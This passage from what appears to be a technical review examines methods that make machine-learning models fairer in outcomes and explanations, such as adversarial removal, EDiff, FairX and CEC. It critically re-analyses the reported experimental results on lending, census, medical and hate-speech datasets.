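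### What a fresh classifier can still find

The guarantee for embeddings assumes the best possible adversary, but the one used in training may be weaker. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the difference. They trained networks on tweets for two tasks, predicting the sentiment of an emoji and predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. Each was split evenly, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

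After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the attribute from the embeddings. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Adversary's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
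| Mention, race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed about 60% of the attacker's advantage over chance in the first row and only about a sixth in the third, although the information seemed almost gone judging by the adversary's accuracy. By the formula above, an attacker accuracy of 63.1% means that a classifier trained on those embeddings could have a parity gap of 0.26. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker for sentiment and race did better than before, at 59.7%.

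The encoder keeps changing during training, so an adversary can fail to predict the group even though the embedding still contains that information. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary learns this rule. If the encoder then swaps the signs, every guess is wrong, but the embedding reveals the group as clearly as before. A new attacker trained on the frozen embeddings quickly learns the new rule.

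Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had removed the information only from the training tweets, because attackers could recover it from those too. They suspected that rare words contributed, because a word that the network seldom sees gets few corrections. The tweets for which attackers consistently identified the writer's race did contain rarer words.

They then tried to strengthen the adversary. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task. In a harder test, where 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, the attacker reached 73.5% without adversarial training and 60.6% with one adversary. Its accuracy was 58.6% with five adversaries, but 70.8% with two and 69.4% with a single, much larger adversary. No setting worked best everywhere,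 and none removed all the information.

Madras and colleagues also found that some group information remained. In the health data, a new network could predict patients' age group from LAFTR's embeddings with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for embeddings trained without a fairness goal and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Some of the remaining information may be harmless, because the training targeted equalised odds, which lets an embedding reveal the group as far as the true label does.

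How much the leftover information matters depends on who uses the embeddings. A bank that deploys a single model can measure the gap between groups in that model's decisions, and information that the final layer ignores does no harm. If a company shares its embeddings, the leftover information is a risk in every later model. Removing it completely may not be the right target, though, because that would force demographic parity on every later classifier, which guarantees some errors when base rates differ between groups.

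### An adversary that explains

*Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, by Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou at the credit company Experian, applies the adversarial idea to explanations. They imagine an outside auditor who builds a simple model of the lender's scores and measures how much it attributes to the protected attribute. The lender's model counts as fair if the auditor finds no difference in this attribution between the groups.

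In the main method, SHAPSqueeze, the auditor's model is a linear regression that predicts the score as βz plus a constant, where z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The SHAP value of z for each person is β(z − average z). Training refits this regression at every step and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared SHAP values.

With only one yes-or-no input, β is the difference between the groups' average scores, so the penalty is the square of that difference multiplied by a constant. The SHAP values add nothing to it. It therefore has the weakness that Lohaus and colleagues identified in penalties on average scores, which is that they ignore the approval threshold. The explanations describe the auditor's regression, so they do not show which features the lender's model uses. The method would differ more from an ordinary penalty on average scores if the auditor's model had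 more inputs, but the experiments do not include such a model.

On a commercial credit dataset with groups defined by age and an approval threshold of 0.85, the strongest penalty pushed every score above the threshold, so the model approved everyone and the parity and equal opportunity gaps fell to zero. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 83.7% because most customers in the data were good risks. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell by about 0.04 to 0.80, while precision rose from 0.76 to 0.98. Those figures imply that the model labelled only about 4% of people as high earners, when about 24% are. A weaker penalty on the credit data gave a more useful model, with a parity gap of 0.035 and a fall in AUC of 0.06.

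In the first case, β was still about 0.006 when both outcome gaps were zero. Hickey and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that their definition catches something the usual metrics miss, but it does so only because β measures scores and the gaps measure decisions.

A second method, SHAPEnforce, changes AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. SHAPEnforce also gives more weight to people with a positive true label whose group lowers their score in the auditor's regression. This needs no gradients, so the auditor could use any kind of model. The outcome gaps shrank on all three datasets, but the attribution gap fell less consistently than with SHAPSqueeze.

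### Measuring the distance between groups

Training can also bring the groups' embeddings closer together without an adversary, by penalising a distance between them. Zhao and colleagues' Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA) does this in a way that is also meant to improve explanations.

They measure the quality of explanations by fidelity and compare the groups among the people with the highest fidelity. Suppose the bank counts the top 20% of its 200 borrowers, 40 people, as having high-quality explanations, and these include 26 of the 100 borrowers in group A and 14 of the 100 in group B. The ratio-based explanation gap is 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12. The value-based explanation gap is the difference in average fidelity between those 26 and those 14. Each prediction counts only as right or wrong before and after masking, so fidelity can only be 1, 0 or −1. Many people therefore tie, and how the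 software breaks ties can affect who is in the top 20%.

At each training step, CFA does the following:

1. It computes everyone's embedding and prediction.
2. It runs an explainer to find each person's top feature.
3. It sets that feature to zero and computes the embeddings again.
4. It adds to the log loss a penalty of λ × (distance between the groups' original embeddings + distance between their masked embeddings), comparing only people with the same true label.

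The idea is that if the classifier gets the same mix of embeddings from both groups before and after masking, masking should change its predictions equally often in both.

The distance can take several forms. The main experiments use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the embeddings onto random directions, sorts each group's values and compares them in order. If group A has the values 1 and 3 along some direction and group B has 3 and 1, the distance is zero because the groups have the same values. Mean squared error compares people in pairs, so it would penalise this case. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the embeddings, so it treats (1, 1) and (3, 3) as identical, but a classifier that approves people whose two numbers add up to more than 4 would approve only the second.

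Zhao and colleagues compared four distances, but only on their Recidivism dataset. The sliced Wasserstein distance gave the smallest parity gap, 0.60 percentage points, against 1.98 for mean squared error, 3.54 for cosine and 3.92 for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cosine had the best AUC and the best overall score, 82.71 to 82.17, though that difference is well within the variation between runs. The published equal opportunity and value-based gaps are the same for cosine and Kullback–Leibler and do not add up to the published scores, so some of those figures are probably misprints.

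### CFA on four datasets

The experiments use four datasets. In Recidivism, which covers bail decisions, the protected attribute is race. In the other three, German Credit and the final grades of Portuguese school students in Portuguese and in mathematics, it is gender. The table compares an ordinary neural network with CFA, in percentage points averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and number of records | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Ratio-based explanation gap | Value-based explanation gap |
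|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, 18,876 | 83.48 → 87.17 | 6.07 → 1.16 | 3.19 → 1.14 | 4.45 → 1.98 | 2.10 → 2.70 |
| German Credit, 1,000 | 63.28 → 70.00 | 39.80 → 7.21 | 31.39 → 4.60 | 4.50 → 10.02 | 8.85 → 12.87 |
| Portuguese grades, 649 | 89.57 → 89.82 | 2.08 → 1.00 | 32.35 → 27.65 | 8.68 → 4.66 | 4.44 → 4.70 |
| Mathematics grades, 649 | 88.60 → 91.00 | 2.14 → 4.59 | 16.89 → 6.22 | 9.60 → 6.08 | 4.22 → 4.00 |

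CFA reduced most of the outcome gaps and was more accurate than the ordinary network on all four datasets. It was less successful at reducing the explanation gaps. The ratio-based gap shrank on three datasets, but the value-based gap shrank on only one, by 0.22 points with a standard deviation of nearly 5. Zhao and colleagues also tested Agarwal and colleagues' reduction method and a reweighting method, both with logistic regression and neither with an explanation objective. In the eight comparisons, covering four datasets and two explanation gaps, CFA never had the smallest gap, while the reduction method had the smallest in five.

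CFA nevertheless had the best overall score on every dataset. The score is utility (the average of AUC, F1 and accuracy) minus the average of the two outcome gaps and the average of the two explanation gaps. On German Credit, CFA scored 53.34, which was 28.6 points above the ordinary network's 24.78. Smaller outcome gaps added 29.7 points to that lead and higher utility added 3.6, while larger explanation gaps subtracted 4.8.

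About 70% of the people in the German dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 of about 82%. CFA's were 70.0% and 81.1%, and its AUC fell from 66.8 to 60.9, so it may have closed the gaps largely by approving nearly everyone.

The ordinary network was also an unusually poor starting point. Han and colleagues trained one for their benchmark on the same dataset, also with gender as the protected attribute, and it had a parity gap of 7.36 points, an accuracy of 75.4% and an AUC of 78.6. Without any fairness method, it was about as fair as CFA by that metric and clearly better at predicting. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the comparison is rough. Han and colleagues also advise against using German Credit to test fairness at all, because the gap is small and varies a lot between runs.

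The best evidence for CFA comes from the Recidivism dataset, because it is much larger than the others and both utility and the two outcome gaps improved. It is also the only dataset on which the explanation gaps clearly fell as λ rose. Zhao and colleagues note that on the other datasets at least one value of λ did better than no penalty, but this could easily happen by chance with five values to choose from and gaps that vary by several points between runs.

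### Do the two kinds of fairness help each other?

Zhao and colleagues started with separate penalties for outcome fairness and explanation fairness. They then dropped the outcome penalty because the explanation penalty already includes it, along with a distance for the masked embeddings. They concluded that reducing bias in the procedure also helps to reduce bias in the results, but any benefit for outcomes may come from the outcome part of the penalty. A proper test would train with each distance alone and then with both, at the same total weight, but the paper does not report one.

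Another of their experiments, which added only the outcome penalty to two existing methods for data arranged in networks, comes closer. Both kinds of fairness improved, which suggests that matching the original embeddings can make explanations fairer too. The experiment didn't test whether the masked distance, the part specific to explanations, helps. In the German results, however, the outcome gaps fell sharply while both explanation gaps grew.

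Even a perfect match on both distances could leave a gap in explanation quality between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the model is right about 80 of them before masking and 70 after. In group A, masking might only turn 10 predictions from right to wrong. In group B, it might turn 30 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Average fidelity is 0.10 in both groups, but if the 20% of people with the highest fidelity count as having high-quality explanations, they include 10 people in A and 30 in B, a ratio-based gap of 0.20. The gap arises because the penalty matches the groups before and after masking, while fidelity measures how masking changes each person's prediction.

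Different base rates can also leave a gap between the groups' average fidelity. If fidelity averages 0.3 for people who repaid and 0.1 for those who defaulted in both groups, but 60% of one group repaid and only 40% of the other, the group averages are 0.22 and 0.18.

### A strong adversary or a good distance

An adversary can in principle find any pattern that distinguishes the groups, if it is flexible enough and its training keeps up with the encoder's. The tweet experiments show that this can fail badly even when the adversary's own score gives no sign of it. A distance penalty avoids much of the instability because there is no adversary to train, but it detects only the differences that its formula measures.

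The sliced Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the embeddings, so training can lower the penalty without making anything fairer. If the encoder halves every number in the embeddings and the final layer doubles its weights, the distance shrinks but all predictions stay the same. Limiting the size of the weights discourages this. Cosine similarity is unaffected by such rescaling, but it ignores differences in length that the classifier may use. For explanations, the distance also relies on the masked feature being the one that matters to the model. If the explainer picks the wrong feature, the second distance compares the groups on an irrelevant change.

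When an adversary receives only predictions, the training objective has no term for explanations, so any effect on explanation difference is a side effect. When either approach works on embeddings, researchers can test for remaining group information by freezing the encoder, training several new classifiers to recover the protected attribute, and evaluating them on people the encoder has never seen. Elazar and Goldberg recommend this test for adversarial training. The CFA experiments do not include it, so their results do not show how much group information the distance penalty removed and how much the final classifier merely stopped using.

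## Can explanations be trained as a third goal?

Making a model's outcomes fairer does not reliably make its explanations more similar across groups, so several methods add a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' explanations. Most of these methods define explainability as having similar explanations across groups. They do not make the model easier to understand, and they usually assume the explainer is faithful to the model.

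### Flipping the protected attribute

Germino and colleagues built their method around a measure called Explanation Difference (EDiff). To calculate it, they set the protected attribute in a person's record to each of its two values in turn and explain the model's score for both versions. They add up the absolute differences between the two explanations over all features, then average over everyone in the data.

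Suppose the average score is 0.50 and a model gives one applicant 0.60 whether the record says "man" or "woman".

| Feature | Attribution as a man | Attribution as a woman | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.20 | +0.12 | 0.08 |
| Debt | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sex | −0.05 | +0.08 | 0.13 |
| Sum | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.26 |

The score is the same both times, but as a woman the applicant gets less credit for income, loses more for debt, and receives a bonus for her sex that makes up the difference. This applicant's total is 0.26. If a second applicant's total were 0.10, the EDiff for the two would be the average, 0.18.

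A person's SHAP scores sum to the difference between the model's score for that person and the average, so flipping the attribute cannot change the model's score by more than the total change in the SHAP scores. If the SHAP scores are exact, an EDiff of zero therefore means that the flip changes nobody's model score.

But a bank can reach an EDiff of zero by deleting the sex column. The model's explanations then cannot depend on sex, even if the model relies heavily on a stand-in for it. The four-line scorecard that deducts points for a stand-in would also have an EDiff of zero. Germino and colleagues include the parity gap in their objective partly to cover cases where explanations match but outcomes do not.

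Flipping one feature can also produce a person who could not exist. The Adult census records include a relationship field with the values "husband" and "wife", so flipping sex alone creates women recorded as husbands. The model has seen almost no such people in training, so its score for them and the explanation of that score are both close to guesses. Popoola and Sheppard note in their survey that if an attribute influences other features, comparing records that differ only in that attribute may not show what a real change would do.

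### Training the explainer alongside the model

The training objective is an equally weighted sum:

loss = (1 − smooth F1) + parity gap + EDiff.

The smooth F1 comes from AnyLoss. EDiff is harder to include because the model keeps changing during training, and recalculating SHAP scores each time would take too long. Germino and colleagues therefore use FastSHAP, a second neural network that learns to output a record's SHAP scores in a single pass. To train it, they pick a random set of features, mask the others, and measure the difference between the model's output and its output with every feature masked. They train the explainer to minimise the squared error between that difference and the sum of its scores for the chosen features. In each round they update the explainer once and then the model once. To save more time, they can calculate EDiff on a sample of the data that grows from 5%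 to 50% during training.

The penalty can fall because the model treats the two versions of a record more alike, or because the explainer has not adapted to changes in the model. The explainer's error ended lower than it started on only five of the nine datasets. To guard against this, Germino and colleagues fit a new explainer to the finished model before they measure EDiff, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained a new attacker on frozen embeddings. But the new explainer is still FastSHAP, so it may make the same kinds of errors as the old one.

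The penalty can also fall if the model's scores become less spread out. Moving every score halfway towards 0.5 halves every attribution, and so halves EDiff, but changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5. The smooth F1 hardly discourages this, because with a steepness of 75, one of the settings tested, a score of 0.55 counts as 0.98 of an approval. Dividing EDiff by the average size of the attributions would stop this shrinkage from lowering the penalty.

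### What the EDiff experiments found

The experiments covered nine datasets, ranging from 173 hospital patients to 60,420 people in the Dutch census, with ten random splits of each. The baselines were an ordinary network trained for F1 and five fairness methods: the reduction, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, adversarial debiasing, a method by Feldman and colleagues that edits the data before training, and xFAIR, which relabels the protected attribute in the test data. The table gives average ranks among all nine methods, where 1 is best.

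| Method | F1 | Parity gap | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 |
| Feldman and colleagues | 2.29 | 6.50 | 5.12 |
| xFAIR | 5.60 | 6.13 | 5.47 |
| Reduction | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 |
| Post-processing | 7.75 | 3.67 | 5.10 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.08 | 6.43 | 7.45 |
| EDiff alone | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 |
| All three terms | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.21 |
| All three terms, growing samples | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.15 |

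The three-term objective ranked well on EDiff and the parity gap and in the middle on F1. The reduction and adversarial debiasing ranked below the ordinary network on EDiff. In one run on the Law School data, for example, adversarial debiasing had a parity gap of 0.0003 but an EDiff of 0.43, because the model lowered men's scores through the sex feature to offset their advantage on other features. The three-term network had a parity gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03. Germino and colleagues chose these two models because they had the best and worst EDiff, so the contrast is not typical.

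None of the five fairness methods is designed to reduce EDiff, so the comparison is lopsided. For instance, the reduction's EDiff would have been zero if Germino and colleagues had left sex out of its inputs.

The same problem affects the best-known result. Germino and colleagues scored each method under every possible weighting a user might give F1, the parity gap and EDiff, and counted how often each method scored best. Theirs did so for 59% of the weightings, Feldman and colleagues' for 17%, and each of the other four for at most 7%. But if all weightings are equally likely, EDiff has more than a tenth of the total weight in 81% of them, and only one of the competing methods had trained for it. The six shares add up to 100%, so the comparison also left out the ordinary network, which had the best average rank on F1.

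They then compared networks that differed only in which terms the loss contained. These are average ranks among eight versions, including the one with growing samples, which did about as well as the full objective:

| Terms in the loss | F1 | Parity gap | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.07 | 6.67 | 7.28 |
| Parity gap | 6.11 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| EDiff | 6.80 | 4.22 | 3.82 |
| F1 and parity gap | 2.53 | 5.33 | 6.11 |
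| F1 and EDiff | 3.50 | 5.65 | 5.32 |
| Parity gap and EDiff | 6.67 | 2.90 | 2.08 |
| All three | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.62 |

Training for the parity gap alone gave a better EDiff rank than training for EDiff alone. Germino and colleagues observe that the parity-only network has no predictive value. Its loss does not reward correct predictions, and the easiest way to close the gap is to give everybody nearly the same score. An explainer then has almost nothing to attribute, so EDiff is also close to zero. A low EDiff is therefore uninformative unless the model also predicts well.

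Adding EDiff to the F1 and parity terms improved the ranks on both kinds of fairness, but the F1 rank worsened from 2.53 to 4.17. Ranks do not show how much the underlying scores changed.

The extra training time is manageable for small networks. On the Dutch census data, one model took 0.07 seconds to train for F1 alone, 9.5 seconds with all three terms, and 1.4 seconds with growing samples. The reduction took 33 seconds.

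### Changing the reference instead of the person

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, leave the person's record unchanged and vary what they compare it with. Their method, FairX, uses integrated gradients with two reference inputs. For a borrower who repaid, these are the average borrower who repaid in group A and the average one in group B. FairX rescales the two resulting explanations to the same length, so shrinking the scores does not help, and penalises the distance between them. The full objective is

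log loss + λ₁ × explanation penalty + λ₂ × equalised odds penalty.

Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 0.01 per thousand and years in the job a weight of 0.02. Among people who repaid, group A averages an income of 50 thousand and six years in the job, while group B averages 44 thousand and four years. Before rescaling, any applicant's two explanations differ by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 for income and 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 for years in the job. The applicant's own income and years cancel out, so the difference is the same for everyone.

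The penalty therefore pushes down the weights of features whose averages differ between groups among people with the same label. This penalises stand-ins for the protected attribute, which EDiff misses. But it also discourages the use of income whenever good borrowers in one group earn more on average, even if the model applies the same formula to everyone. The method assumes that a group's average is a sensible reference, although the average of a yes-or-no feature, such as owning a home, describes no actual person.

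Popoola and Sheppard compared FairX with an ordinary network and five fairness methods. The table shows the changes from the ordinary network to FairX, averaged over five folds:

| Dataset | F1 | Equalised odds gap | Explanation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.190 → 0.066 |
| COMPAS | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.193 → 0.034 |
| Adult | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.191 → 0.054 |
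| Bank Marketing | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.169 → 0.057 |

FairX reduced explanation disparity by 65% to 82%, with almost no change in F1. However, two of the datasets are poor tests of whether reducing disparity lowers F1. On German Credit, the networks hardly beat the F1 of a model that approves everyone. On COMPAS, the F1 of 0.967 for predicting reoffending is implausibly high, which suggests that some feature in the data reveals the label. Adult and Bank Marketing are better evidence, and on both FairX made explanations more alike with little or no loss of F1. It hardly changed the equalised odds gap on Adult.

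On COMPAS, they also trained the network with each penalty alone and with both:

| Penalties | Explanation disparity | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Equalised odds | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Explanation | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Both | 0.023 | 0.017 |

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that pursuing outcome fairness alone made explanations 14% worse. But the outcome penalty did not change the outcome gap at all, so this run is not evidence of how fairer outcomes affect explanations. The 14% is also a change of only 0.004 in disparity, which is small next to the standard deviation of 0.018 between folds for the network without penalties in the main experiment. That network had a disparity of 0.193 in the main experiment but 0.030 here, so the two experiments must differ in some important way.

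### Matching people instead of flipping them

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use a related method, counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC), that avoids both the flip and the two references. It compares each person with the nearest person in the other group who has the same true label, using only features that experts regard as legitimate grounds for the decision to find the match. Because the match comes from the data, it cannot be an impossible combination such as a female husband.

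CEC explains both people relative to the same reference. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate why with someone who earns 60 in a group that averages 50, matched with someone who earns 62 in a group that averages 55. With each group's average as the reference, income contributes in proportion to 10 for the first person and 7 for the second, and the difference of 3 comes from the group averages. With a shared reference of 50, the contributions are proportional to 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 is the real difference in income. The objection to separate references also applies to FairX, because for a linear model its disparity comes only from the group averages.

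The method rescales both explanations to length 1 and takes half the distance between them, so 0 means identical explanations and 1 means opposite ones. The objective adds the average squared distance and an equalised odds penalty to the log loss. Calculating the explanations makes training three to five times slower.

CEC depends on which features are listed as legitimate. On German Credit, the list consisted of the loan's amount and duration, the instalment rate, time at the current address, age, and the numbers of existing credits and dependents. Savings and past repayment are in the dataset but not on the list. Two people who match on the list may have very different savings, and a scorecard that applies one formula to both will then give different explanations, which CEC counts as a difference in reasoning. Popoola and Sheppard argue that the quality of the match limits such leftover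 differences, but they measure that quality only on the listed features. This makes it hard to accept their finding that, under the reduction, about 90% of people in German Credit got the same decision as their match but for different reasons.

On Adult, CEC cut the explanation distance from 0.478 to 0.083 and the equalised odds gap from 0.124 to 0.062, while AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.876. On German Credit, the explanation distance fell from 0.559 to 0.208. On US mortgage data, it fell from 0.360 to 0.159 according to the results table, although the paper's text gives the final figure as 0.26. On synthetic data, where the true labels depended only on legitimate features, the distance fell slightly, from 0.293 to 0.275.

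Popoola and Sheppard also trained a model on German Credit with the explanation penalty but no outcome penalty. The equalised odds gap fell from 0.26 to exactly zero, which they interpret as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes fair outcomes. But the model's F1 was 0.8235, which matches the score for approving everyone to four decimal places. The model almost certainly did approve everyone, which would explain the zero gap. The paper does report that heavier explanation penalties pushed the model towards near-constant predictions.

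Popoola and Sheppard also found that no other method dominated CEC on any of 20 test folds when the goals were F1, the equalised odds gap and the explanation distance. But the method with the lowest explanation distance cannot be dominated, however badly it predicts, an advantage they acknowledge.

### When differences cancel out

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, differences between the groups' explanations cancelled out and left no outcome gap. The same can happen inside a network. In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) train networks that convert a medical image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then use a linear final layer to compute a score. Each number contributes its value times its weight, and the score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

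Suppose the final layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 4. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a group is 0.10 above average on the first number and 0.07 below average on the second. The group's contributions to the score differ from the average by +0.30 and −0.28, so its average score is only 0.02 above average. The absolute differences add up to 0.58, about 97% of which cancels out. A gap in average scores can never be larger than the sum of the absolute differences in contributions, but it can be much smaller. Reducing the contribution gaps to zero therefore closes the score gap, but the score gap can also close while large contribution gaps remain.

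Their objective is log loss + λ₁ × score gap + λ₂ × contribution gap, with both gaps measured separately for each true label. They tested it on skin-lesion images, with gender as the protected attribute, and on eye scans for glaucoma, with race as the protected attribute. On each dataset, they added the contribution penalty to three existing penalties for equalised odds. The hypervolume of the front between balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) and the equalised odds gap increased in all six comparisons, by 1.5% to 10.6%. Among models with balanced accuracy close to that of the best unpenalised model, the extra penalty lowered the smallest equalised odds gap by 9% to 39%. The largest reduction was from 5.99 to 3.67 percentage points, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

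Part of the improvement may come from having more models to choose from. The experiments used five settings of each existing penalty but 25 of each combination, and formed the fronts from test results. With five times as many attempts, a method is more likely to produce a model that extends the front by chance. Giving the existing penalties 25 settings each would make the comparison fairer.

This approach compares group averages, so it needs no separate explainer and no flip. But the contributions depend on how the network happens to arrange its embedding. In the example, the network could replace the first number with (3 × first + 4 × second)/5, give it a weight of 5, and give the other number a weight of zero. Every score would stay the same, but the contribution gap would fall from 0.58 to 0.02. A smaller contribution gap is therefore weak evidence that the model judges both groups on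 similar grounds. The improvement in equalised odds does not depend on this interpretation.

### Training on human reasons

People can also supply the explanations that a model should match. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) use HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their labels. The protected attribute is the group that a post is about, such as women, refugees or Jewish people.

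Their objective combines three terms:

log loss + 0.2 × rationale loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss.

The rationale loss trains the network to predict which words the annotators marked. The adversarial loss comes from an adversary that takes the embeddings as input, as in LAFTR. Talukdar and colleagues measure how well the words with the highest attributions match the marked words, average this for each of eight groups, and take the difference between the highest and lowest averages. They do not train on this gap directly, because it involves a maximum over groups and depends on the explainer.

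The measure assesses plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement. It does not assess faithfulness, because a model might highlight the words people would choose and still rely on something else.

An ablation separates the effects of the two additions. The gaps here come from integrated gradients.

| Added to the ordinary loss | Accuracy | Match with marked words | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
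| Nothing | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Rationale loss | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| Both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The rationale loss improved the match for everyone but hardly narrowed the gap. The adversary, which is not given explanations, produced most of the reduction in the gap. The pattern was the same with SHAP. Another results table lists the ordinary network's accuracy as only 69.2%, so the improvement from the full method could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 7.

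Raising the adversary's weight from 0.1 to 1.0 halved the average gap, from 0.048 to 0.024. F1 averaged over the three classes peaked at 0.739 with a weight of 0.5 and fell to 0.733 at 1.0. Groups with few posts, such as refugees, make the gap noisy. The method also needs annotators whose markings are equally reliable for every group, and few lending or medical datasets have annotators' markings.

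### Is there a trilemma?

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard describe a "trilemma" in which no model can maximise accuracy, outcome fairness and process fairness at once. They credit the idea partly to Germino and colleagues and say that the trilemma reflects structural tensions, not just engineering difficulties. But they also say that the best solutions for pairs of these goals need not conflict.

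Some experiments do show a loss in predictive performance. Models trained with the EDiff objective ranked better on both kinds of fairness but worse on F1. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that two methods for removing unfair features or reducing their influence improved both kinds of fairness but slightly reduced performance. CEC lowered AUC on Adult. Germino and colleagues' ablation also shows that results on a goal usually get worse when it is left out of the loss, but this reflects a lack of training for that goal and doesn't show that the goals are incompatible.

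Other experiments show gains on all three goals. CEC raised F1 on the synthetic data from 0.937 to 0.951 while reducing the outcome gap and the explanation distance. In four of the six medical comparisons, adding the contribution penalty raised balanced accuracy and reduced both the equalised odds gap and the contribution gap. The baseline models may not have been on the Pareto front, so these gains do not show that the goals never conflict. *GESD* (2026) searches for the Pareto front, using a measure of how stable explanations are for each group.

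The FairX experiments suggest that outcome and process fairness are mostly independent. Across the 140 models, the correlation between the equalised odds gap (outcome) and explanation disparity (process) was weakly positive, at 0.24. It was 0.38 on German Credit and about zero on Adult. If the two kinds of fairness generally conflicted, the correlation would be negative.

Accuracy, equal outcomes and equal explanations across groups do not always conflict. If two groups have the same distribution of features, and those features perfectly determine who repays, a model that predicts repayment from them is perfectly accurate and has no gap between the groups in outcomes or explanations.

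Gains on all three goals cannot be guaranteed either. In the earlier lending example, repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B. Separate thresholds closed the parity gap but lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 71.3%. If the model's only inputs are the repayment probability and the group, flipping the group then changes the decision for everyone between the two thresholds, so EDiff is above zero.

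If EDiff must also be zero, the rule has to treat applicants with the same repayment probability the same way, whatever their group. The best such rule that satisfies parity never uses the protected attribute, but its accuracy is only 65.8%. It approves people whose repayment probability is between 41% and 60% or above 87%. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying is refused while someone with a 45% chance gets a loan, because every applicant above 60% belongs to group A and parity requires the bank to refuse some of them.

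## Does a good explanation score show that a model is fair?

Training a model to give similar explanations across groups makes sense only if similar explanations are evidence of fairness. One theorem supports this link for one kind of explanation and one kind of fairness.

### What equal attributions guarantee

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) defines equal treatment as feature attributions that are statistically independent of the protected attribute, and proves that it implies statistical parity. A person's SHAP scores add up to that person's model score minus the average, so if the SHAP scores have the same distribution in both groups, the model scores do too. Any single threshold then approves the same share of each group.

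The condition is demanding because the SHAP scores have to match jointly, not just one feature at a time. Suppose a model starts from 0.45, adds 0.1 for a high income and subtracts 0.1 for a low one, and does the same for savings. Half of each group has a high income and half has high savings. In group A, the same people have both, while in group B, everyone has exactly one. For each feature, half of each group gets +0.1 and half gets −0.1, so the groups look the same when compared one feature at a time. But half of group A scores 0.65 and everyone in group B scores 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 approves half of A and nobody in B.

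The theorem also assumes exact SHAP scores and covers only parity. When base rates differ, a useful model cannot satisfy both parity and equalised odds, so one that achieves equal treatment must violate equalised odds.

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the attributions. If the attributions are independent of the group, the inspector's AUC on new people will be about 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 can also mean that the inspector is weak, a problem Elazar and Goldberg found with adversaries.

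### Why the converse fails

Parity does not imply equal treatment, because differences in attributions can cancel out, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on artificial data.

A simple but possibly incomplete check for fairness looks only at the attribution of the protected attribute. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) treats parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP score for that attribute. Its model, trained to imitate the COMPAS ratings, had an average absolute SHAP score of 0.05 for race, compared with 0.01 after race was shuffled at random.

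Mougan and colleagues' counterexample uses a feature that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and defines the group as the square of that feature, so one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −2 and 2. If a model uses only the feature, the group's SHAP score is zero, whichever way the explainer fills in unknown values. But a threshold of 1.5 approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

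Deleting the protected attribute reduces its SHAP score to zero, but the model can still be unfair. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) compares random forests trained to predict income from US census data with and without sex as an input. On the Adult dataset, deleting sex reduced the parity gap only from 0.165 to 0.152, and the SHAP scores of marital status and family relationship grew. On 2023 data, the gap fell from 0.108 to 0.064 in California and from 0.256 to 0.129 in Louisiana.

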